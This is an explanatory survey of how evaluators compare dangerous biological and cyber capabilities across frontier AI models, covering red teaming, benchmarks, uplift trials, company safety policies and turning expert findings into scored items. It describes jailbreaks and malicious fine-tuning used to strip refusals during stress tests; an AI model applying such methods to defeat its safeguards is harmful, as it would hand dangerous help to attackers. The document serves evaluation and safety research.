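# Shared baselines for comparing the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI models

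## What red teaming, evaluations and baselines are

A shared baseline is a test that evaluators run under common conditions and read against common reference scores, so that they can compare AI models from several developers. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Evaluators test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry or cyber attack. Companies and governments partly rely on such tests in decisions about releasing a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts.

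Some evidence of a model's dangerous capabilities comes from red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful output from the model. The results are hard to repeat, and even harder to compare when two companies have hired different experts and given them different instructions.

The vocabulary is not settled either. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published two short taxonomies to clarify it, one general and one for biology. Both distinguish between red teaming, benchmark evaluations and controlled studies with human participants.

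### Three ways of testing

In red teaming, testers act as attackers and search for harm that a model could do or assist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes it from other tests by how closely the testers imitate a particular threat actor. Testers also choose the next prompt based on the model's reply, so they can find risks that nobody had thought to list.

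A red team that obtains a dangerous answer shows that the model can produce one, but failing to obtain one is much weaker evidence that the model can't. Bengio and colleagues point out that flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have little access or few resources, and that results depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model may use. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming exercises stop once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could do anything with it.

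A benchmark evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and the virology test VCT, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions that doctoral-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. Because every model gets the same questions and marking is mostly automatic, evaluators can compare the scores of different models, or of a developer's new and old models, at low cost and as often as they like. They can also use red-team findings to write the questions.

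Benchmarks measure the risk of harm only indirectly. Cyber benchmarks often consist of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden token. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a later technical report, acknowledges that these exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, adds that automated tests are poor at modelling the back-and-forth between a model and a person misusing it.

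Controlled studies measure how well people perform tasks with and without a model. Researchers divide participants into a group that has the model and a group that has only other resources, such as web search, and give both the same tasks. Uplift is the usual name for how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

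Such studies take considerable effort. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little experience of biology, to use either the internet alone (76) or a large language model (77). The programme had 39 sessions. Twenty-five participants dropped out early or missed too many sessions, and four in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools.

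Results across such studies differ widely. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 randomised exercise with 15 red-team cells that found no significant uplift, a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants that found at most a mild and statistically insignificant uplift, and a 2026 study in which 57 novices answered about four times as accurately with AI models as without. These results can't be read as a trend, because the participants and tasks changed as the models improved, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

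A controlled study can also overstate or understate the danger a model poses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. A study that finds no effect may have had too few participants to detect one.

### What a model can do and what a user can get

Developers add safeguards to a model before they release it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Any test score therefore depends on whether these safeguards were in place. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test without them a maximal capability evaluation. This test is meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so evaluators may use extra training, careful prompting and added tools. A safeguard evaluation comes afterwards and measures what harmful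 capabilities users can still access.

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model without safeguards answers 90 of them correctly, scoring 45%. The public version of the same model refuses 160 questions, attempts 40 and gets 18 right. If the evaluators count refusals as errors, it scores 9%, even though the model's knowledge may be unchanged. The 9% describes what an ordinary user gets by asking, while the 45% is a better guide to what someone can get after finding a way around the refusals.

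Dividing the 18 correct answers by the 40 attempts gives 45% again, but this figure is based on only a fifth of the test, quite possibly the less hazardous questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, corrects scores for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused half or more of its samples. The invented model refused 80%, so its result would be marked low-confidence.

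Some developers keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, even attackers with few resources can often defeat refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) or a little further training. A model's score without safeguards matters most when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its internal parameters. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy, and Zhang observes that its new owner can disable the filters and train the refusals away.

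### Three meanings of "baseline"

A score of 45% means little without something to compare it with. People who test AI models use "baseline" to mean at least three different comparisons.

A *human baseline* is the score that a defined group of people gets on the same test under stated conditions. The baseline participants for *ABC-Bench* were biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, working without AI.

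A *reference model* is an already released model that evaluators run on the same test as a new model. If the new model does consistently worse than a reference model that its developer has already judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is acceptable too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment.

The remaining sense of "baseline" is the *level of risk without the model*, meaning how much harm people could do with what they already have. Amazon's threshold for treating a model as critically dangerous, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". In a controlled study, the control group's score approximates this level of risk.

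The invented 45% reads quite differently against each of them. All the comparison scores below are invented as well.

| Baseline | Comparison score | What 45% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline: experts without AI | 30% | The model outscores specialists on this test |
| | 80% | The model is far from specialist level |
| Reference model: an earlier release | 44% | Little has changed since that release |
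| | 20% | The score has more than doubled |
| No model: novices with web search only | 40% | The model adds little to what novices could do anyway |
| | 9% | Novices do five times as well with the model |

The bottom two rows contain a trap. There the 45% has to be the score of novices *using* the model, and a model's own score cannot stand in for it. Novices may fail to draw out what the model knows, or fail to notice when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues accordingly want every study to have separate conditions for people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their measure of uplift is a ratio:

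U = (score of people with the model) / (score of people without it)

For the last two rows, the ratio is 45/40, or about 1.1, and 45/9, or 5. Vaccaro and colleagues offer 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a study should be large enough to detect. But a rise from 1% to 5% also gives a ratio of 5, even though most participants still fail. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. They treat that case as a warning that the model has made something new possible.

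Different baselines can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. By Zhang's account, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting and practical knowledge, and other open-weight models of the time did about as well. Compared with those models, the release changed little. But the best models on the test, including open-weight ones, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which makes the result much more worrying. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk.

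The human baseline and the no-model level are easy to confuse because both may be scores that people obtained without AI. The human baseline uses experts to mark a level of skill that a model might reach, while the no-model level uses a control group to represent the people in the threat model and show what they can already do. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model could help. Even a good control group measures ability, not risk. To estimate risk, an analyst also needs some estimate of how many people would attempt the harm and how often they would succeed outside a study.

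Another difficulty with the no-model level is that it changes over time. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. By that definition, last year's models are part of the background. Each new release may then add only a little risk to the one before, while the total increase over a world without any such models keeps growing. A developer that reports a small marginal risk should say which background it used.

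### Where the idea came from

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes a trial project in biology that was an early attempt to make expert probing of frontier models repeatable. Over six months, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts testing whether the company's model could produce harmful biological information. Anthropic wanted to "evaluate a baseline of risk" and to find a method it could repeat in other fields, including automated tests based on the experts' knowledge.

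The experts began with threat models. Causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information in combination, so a single alarming answer was weak evidence of danger. The experts had to decide how accurate the model would need to be, and how often, to be dangerous. They worked through a secure interface that lacked the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. They still had to learn to jailbreak the model, which suggests that its refusal training remained in place. The project fell somewhere between a capability test and a safeguard test, in the Forum's later terms.

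Anthropic reported that its model sometimes gave accurate, detailed and useful answers at an expert level. This was rare in most of the areas studied but more frequent in some. Larger models seemed more capable. The company thought that models without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with internet access alone, and could let them do some things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and expected real danger within two or three years if nobody acted. It also found that changing the training and filtering the output reduced the harmful material.

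The evidence behind these statements is thin by later standards. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, gave no scores and described no control group, so its comparison with the internet rested on informed judgement. It named a measured comparison with a search engine as an important future experiment. Its "baseline of risk" was thus closer to an initial assessment to compare later models with, and was not the level of risk without the model. As for the forecast, Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, which is a weaker result than finding that they would.

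A baseline measurement is useful to others only if they can repeat it. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (June 2024) observed that developers might test for the same threat with different techniques, and that even those who chose the same technique might apply it quite differently. This made it hard to compare the safety of different systems objectively. Anthropic asked policymakers to fund the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop common standards.

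In January 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that the leading companies were still using incompatible tasks, criteria and ways of reporting. Part of the disagreement is over which users the tests are about. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026, and found that they define the least skilled user of concern in biology differently. For Amazon it is a "non-subject matter expert", for OpenAI anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and for G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, a person with only introductory biology experience. A model might be useful to a graduate in a neighbouring science but not to someone who has taken one introductory course. Two developers could therefore each report that their model gives a novice no significant help, but mean different levels of skill by "novice".

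## Which decisions need a comparison across developers

A developer can settle many safety questions by testing only its own model, such as whether a new filter blocks more harmful answers than the old one. A decision requires other developers' scores when it depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. This applies when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, when its safety policy makes its duties depend on what competitors do, and when a government has to judge quickly how much difference a new model makes.

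### Releasing open weights

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but that figure is of little use once someone has trained a model to stop refusing. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

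The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

They then compared it with existing models. They used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to represent what an attacker could already download. They also used OpenAI's closed model o3, because the company had already judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Choosing o3 made the comparison stricter, because OpenAI had a stronger product, ChatGPT Agent, that it already treated as High in biology.

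The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the rest. Compared with three open-weight models on these tests, it was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and within the margin of error of all three on long written answers. It was clearly ahead of all three on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at cyber attack, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it had hints.

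Wallace and colleagues concluded that any added biological capability would be small and would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, although an attacker could presumably have improved Kimi K2 in the same way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities. This error was on the safe side for the release decision, since it made gpt-oss look further ahead of its competitors than it was. But the competitors' scores were too low for judging how dangerous open-weight models had become as a group. The set of competitors also went out of date during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests, which left DeepSeek R1 as the only other open-weight model in that comparison.

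The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, with 12 other models. Reflection used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, and ran every automated biology test three times. The table gives its results on four tests from SecureBio. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected as possible weapons.

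| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| Advanced biology (World-Class Biology) | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology (VCT, text-only questions) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | tied for 3rd |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1st |

Beam ranks in the middle of the field on general biology and at the top on dangerous pathogens, so a developer could support either description by publishing only one test. As with gpt-oss, the interpretation of the HPCT result also depends on the baseline. Beam looks ordinary next to other models, because only one point separates the top five. Compared with the expert reference of 31%, all 13 models scored high, with a minimum of 48.3%, and Beam scored almost twice the reference. Reflection based its conclusion on the comparison with other models,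 calling Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and rating the model "Limited".

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus and did no laboratory work. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Almost all of the difference came from one Kimi user, who scored 56. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

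Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The zeros suggest that most novices could not complete this task with either model. But no group worked without a model, so the trial could not measure how much either one adds to a web search.

Equal scores also don't guarantee equal danger. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores leave out, among other things, how easy a model is to run and fine-tune and how often it invents facts. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. A model that matches its competitors on every test but needs much less computing power could still give more people the same ability. Beam refuses more than most models, declining 64.6% of high-risk biological requests on one test where ten of the other twelve models declined 35.9% or fewer. But refusals are a weak protection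 in an open-weight model, as OpenAI's own fine-tuning showed.

### Company rules that refer to competitors

Some companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 safety policies, gives several examples. Google DeepMind assesses its critical capability levels relative to "widely available" models. Version 3.0 of its policy also lets it justify a release by how little risk the model adds relative to competitors, which version 2.0 did not. Meta's threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, if two models had the same dangerous ability, neither would meet the threshold, because neither would uniquely enable the scenario. Meta can't apply this threshold without knowing what other companies' models can do.

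Anthropic has gone further in making its duties conditional. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Even then, it said it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that doing so would add little to the total risk.

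Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause on its own. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. Anthropic instead adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", meant to keep it in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, made two minor clarifications.

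Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a further argument about incentives. Under the old policy, a finding of high capability could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to make such a finding. Critics were not persuaded that the revision was modest. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argued that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

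The change makes evidence about other companies more important. Anthropic now has to find out whether a competitor's model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and whether the competitor has them. A shared baseline could help with the first question. If two companies' models both score 60 on the same biology test, outsiders have some reason to expect similar safeguards from both. But the score doesn't show whether either company filters requests or protects its weights from theft, so the safeguards need a separate check. Anthropic also says it can't yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Until it does, outsiders will struggle to tell when a condition that depends on those thresholds applies.

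### Government triage

Governments sometimes have only days to judge a new model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 11 days later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's cyber capabilities and found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

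The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news report on the assessment, says that Kimi K3 outperformed the previous Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and set a new high for open-weight models. Its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. The institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine. Because models from several developers had taken the same test, officials could see that Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best closed models but would give the public a more capable model than any it could already download.

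AISI has also measured the gap between open and closed models in months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A gap in months depends on how fast the closed models are improving as well as on the difference in scores. As a rough approximation:

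gap in months = (difference in points) / (points that closed models gain per month)

Suppose open-weight models are 20 points behind closed models. If closed models gain 2 points a month, the open-weight models are 10 months behind. If closed models speed up to 5 points a month and the difference stays at 20 points, the lag shrinks to 4 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink without open-weight models catching up in points.

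Months are still the more useful unit for people who defend computer systems, because they measure the time between a new attack capability appearing in a model whose developer controls access and appearing in one that anybody can run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. But the estimate covers cyber tasks and doesn't show that the gap is the same in biology.

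### Why company labels cannot replace a common test

It would be much quicker to compare the danger ratings that developers give their own models. Unfortunately, the ratings describe different things.

| Company and label | What the label describes | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, in biology | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats | What novices could do without the model |
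| Reflection: Limited | The model causes no material shift between attack and defence, and no material growth in threats | Comparable open-weight models |
| Reflection: Critical, in cyber attack | The model contributes decisively to a severe attack or to a broad advantage for attackers | Released open-weight models, and frontier models without robust safeguards |
| Anthropic: ASL-3, under its earlier policy | A set of safeguards that the company must apply | Capability levels set in the policy |

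OpenAI's High level describes an ability, while Reflection's Limited level largely describes how a model differs from its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its new policy, explains that the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were names for sets of safeguards. Even levels with the same name may not mean the same thing. OpenAI also has a level called Critical, but defines it as part of its own scale.

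Developers could give the same model quite different labels. For example, a new open-weight model might help novices a great deal when five other open-weight models already help them just as much. Reflection could rate the new model Limited because it adds nothing to what people can already download. OpenAI could rate it High if the comparison is between novices who have the model and novices who have no model. OpenAI's definition refers to "counterfactual" uplift, meaning uplift over what would have happened otherwise, but that word alone doesn't settle whether the novices in the comparison already have existing open-weight models.

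Labels also don't show how far apart two models' test results are. Two models with the same label may differ by 20 points, while two on either side of a threshold may differ by only one. Readers can apply either company's rule to both models if they have results from a common test, but they can't work out the results from the labels alone.

### The ratchet objection

Small marginal risks can add up to a large total, and a rule that permits anything no worse, or only slightly worse, than what already exists does not limit that total. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on a test of dangerous biology, and developers may release a new model if it beats the current best by no more than 5 points. Six developers do this in turn. The last column adds a fixed limit of 50, which the developers' rule does not include.

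| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Increase over the original 30 | Position against a fixed limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 5 | Below |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 10 | Below |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 15 | Below |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 20 | At the limit |
| 5 | 55 | 5 | 25 | Above |
| 6 | 60 | 5 | 30 | Above |

Every release passes without anyone cheating, yet together they add 6 × 5 = 30 points and double the original score. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own approach and warned that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any clear jump. The review of company policies raises a related worry that if one company lowers its safeguard standards, the baseline the others measure themselves against also falls.

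An attacker's total capability may matter far more than the size of any single addition to it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's skills and resources to a ladder up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. In this analogy, several additions to the ladder may change little before one more of the same size lets the attacker reach the gate. A rule based only on the latest addition cannot distinguish the one that reaches the gate from those before it.

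Comparing a model with its competitors is still useful, because holding a model back prevents very little harm if anyone can already download one that scores the same and is just as cheap and usable. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Developers can keep the relative comparison and also compare each release with a fixed reference. In the example, the fourth release would then fail because it reaches 50, even though it adds only 5 points. Wallace and colleagues also want open-weight developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models. Their use of o3 was a partial step towards this, since a competitor's new release does not change o3's score or OpenAI's judgement of it. But the reference is only as reliable as that judgement.

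Choosing the fixed limit is hard. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored above the expert reference of 31% on HPCT, so a developer that used the expert score as its limit would have had to hold back every one of them. Reflection gave Beam a rating of Limited despite its score. It had some reason to discount the expert reference, because a written test measures risk only indirectly, but it did not say what score would be too high. Other companies have not solved this either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies less than 25% for stating, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept.

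The limit also becomes harder to defend once somebody has crossed it. If one company publishes the weights of a model that scores 50, its competitors can reasonably say that holding back their own 50-point models would achieve little. Allowing them to release models that score 55 would start the ratchet again. Agreeing to go no higher than 50 would at least stop the total from growing, but only if every developer capable of exceeding 50 accepted the limit. Anthropic gave much the same problem as its reason for making its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

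## Turning expert red-teaming into scored test questions

Experts who probe a model produce transcripts, notes and an opinion about how dangerous it is. To compare that model with another company's, evaluators need questions with fixed wording and a rule for marking the answers. Someone therefore has to turn the experts' findings into test questions, which test writers call items.

### The procedure

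The work begins with a threat model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend pairing each area of testing with a starting hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The hypothesis affects which experts a developer hires. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading and biased pictures.

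OpenAI then asks the experts to probe the model, with open-ended instructions when it wants to find new risks and narrower ones when it already has particular threats in mind. It also chooses which version of the model they see. Experts can measure capability on an early version without safeguards, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that such versions are harder to use and generally don't show everything the finished model can do.

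Each red-teamer records the prompt and the reply (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a risk level on a set scale, and the reasons for choosing that level. The reasons are especially useful because whoever later writes the marking rule has to know why the expert found an answer alarming. OpenAI then decides which findings break its existing policies and whether any others call for a new policy.

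Keeping only the questions that drew dangerous answers can bias a test meant to compare developers. Suppose experts try 400 questions on model A, which gives dangerous answers to 200 of them. Model B would also give dangerous answers to 200, but only 100 of those are the same questions. If evaluators build the test from A's 200 failures, A gives a dangerous answer every time and B only half the time, although the two did equally badly on the full set. Evaluators can reduce this bias by having the experts probe several models or write questions directly from the threat model. For *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed at least a consensus to be included. The researchers then checked which topics were missing and had more prompts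 written to cover them.

The next step is to standardise the inputs. A red-teamer's most revealing prompt may depend on ten earlier messages, so the test item must include whatever the model needs from them. Anthropic says its experts gradually standardise their inputs as they come to understand the problem. Small choices at this stage can change the scores. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, in a November 2026 research post, Anthropic warned that results may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and on how the answer options are arranged.

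The writers also need scoring rules that let other people reach the expert's verdict. A multiple-choice item needs only an answer key, but an open question needs a rubric that lists what a marker should look for and how many points each criterion is worth. In a test of biological misuse that the company Gray Swan ran for Reflection, each rubric had five or six criteria worth 18 points in total, and an attempt needed 13 points to pass.

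A language model can then write variants of each item. Anthropic uses one to produce hundreds or thousands of them in a fraction of the time people would need. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write new prompts based on the red-teamers' originals. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the prompts that broke the rules or rewritten them sufficiently.

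Evaluators need to know which scenario each variant came from, because fifty rewordings of one scenario add little new information. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models disclose dangerous biomedical details, gives each item an identifier that records its domain, scenario, type of approach and variant. Evaluators can then group the variants by scenario when they calculate the uncertainty of a score.

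Finally, the evaluators pilot the items and remove those that don't discriminate, meaning that they don't separate stronger models from weaker ones. A simple measure is:

D = (share of strong models that pass the item) − (share of weak models that pass it)

An item with D near zero does not separate the two groups. A negative D often points to a mistake in the question or the answer key. Evaluators need some independent evidence of which models are stronger, such as their scores on the rest of the test.

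### From a failed loaf to a scored item

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help a beginner with an ordinary kitchen rescue a failed loaf. A professional baker tests a model by describing soda bread that came out dense and tasted of soap, and mentions that she used ordinary milk instead of buttermilk. The model lists eight possible causes and recommends a hotter oven.

The baker recognises the cause at once. Buttermilk is acidic, and baking soda needs an acid to release the gas that makes the bread rise. Without enough acid, the loaf stays dense and the leftover soda tastes soapy. She records that the model listed the right cause but failed to use the details to identify it.

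The test question based on her finding reads, "I made soda bread from 450 g of flour, a teaspoon of baking soda, a teaspoon of salt and 400 ml of ordinary milk instead of buttermilk. It was dense and tasted soapy. What most likely went wrong, and how can I fix the recipe if I have no buttermilk?"

She then helps to write the rubric, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10.

| What the marker looks for | Points |
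|---|---|
| Names the missing acid as the most likely cause | 4, or 1 if it is only one entry in a list |
| Explains that leftover soda causes the soapy taste | 2 |
| Suggests adding an acid such as lemon juice, or using baking powder instead of soda | 2 |
| Gives a usable amount | 2 |
| Recommends more baking soda | Total capped at 3 |

An answer that names the missing acid, explains the taste and suggests lemon juice without an amount gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and passes. The model's original list gets 1. A third answer earns 6 points for identifying the cause and explaining the taste, but the cap cuts its score to 3 because it also tells the baker to double the soda. Without the cap, the rubric would give a fairly good score to advice that makes the bread worse.

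A language model then writes 20 variants with scones, pancakes and different quantities. The baker rejects one that replaces the buttermilk with yoghurt, because yoghurt is also acidic and so a lack of acid can't be the right answer. A reviewer who doesn't bake could easily miss the error.

The evaluators pilot this item and three others on ten weak and ten strong models.

| Item | Weak models that pass | Strong models that pass | D | Decision |
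|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soda bread | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | Keep |
| The purpose of yeast | 10 | 10 | 0 | Remove from the comparison |
| A fault with two equally likely causes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rewrite |
| A sunken cake, with the wrong answer in the key | 7 | 2 | −0.5 | Correct the key |

The decision about the second item would be less simple if it tested a dangerous capability. If every model can do something that an attacker needs, the item is useless for ranking the models but still important for judging the risk. Evaluators can leave it out of the comparison score and report it separately. If they dropped it entirely, the test would look harder, and the models safer, each time a dangerous ability became universal.

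### Why the assumed adversary has to match

Two developers can follow the same procedure and still get results that can't be compared if they had different attackers in mind. Zhang wants evaluators to describe the adversary before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time.

An attacker's prior knowledge affects which questions belong in the test. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a state weapons programme with a small cell of extremists. The state would have detailed questions about the newest techniques, while the cell would need much more basic help. A model that explains the basics well could look dangerous on a test built around the cell and harmless on one built around the state.

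Money and time affect how many attempts the model should get. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

The chance of at least one success is 23% with 5 attempts and 99% with 100. For the same model and task, a developer who imagines an amateur with a free weekend could therefore report 23%, while one who imagines a well-funded group could report 99%.

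The 99% figure also holds only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This is often easy in a cyber attack, where the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In biology, finding out may require a laboratory, so the result depends on the attacker's infrastructure as well as money and time.

Most developers give too little detail to settle such questions. Zhang found that four of the 12 safety policies describe no threat actor for either cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Five describe none for cyber attacks. The policy of the start-up Magic is unusually specific. It refers to a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing, and an evaluator could design a test around this person. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them, which gives an evaluator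 much less information for designing a test.

Zhang compares the problem to ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Ratings from six large agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what the agencies included accounted for 38% of the divergence. AI developers risk the same confusion if each chooses its own adversary without saying so.

A profile would show readers that a test of novices and a test of experts measure different things, though it would not make their scores comparable. It would also let evaluators pick out the results that do assume the same adversary. But Zhang's scheme is still a proposal, and large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no descriptions of threat actors.

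### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

The fullest public example of turning expert red-teaming into test questions is a series of three papers on bacterial weapons. The researchers, from Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, objected to tests that collect thousands of separate questions without linking them to the steps of an attack. The overall score would understate the risk if a model failed 75% of the questions but its answers to the other 25% gave fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task.

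Ackerman and colleagues therefore started with the attack and worked down through five levels. *Categories* are broad activities such as acquisition or production, and *elements* are their parts. *Tasks* are specific things an attacker would have to do. *Queries* are questions the attacker might have while doing a task. *Prompts* are the exact words evaluators give the model, and one query may need several of them. For example, one task is to identify weapons that suit an organisation's goals and abilities, and a query under it is which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have historically favoured.

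| Stage | People or sources | Produced | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories and elements | 10 biosecurity experts | 9 categories with 27 elements | All |
| Tasks | The same 10 experts | 117, after merging duplicates | 117 |
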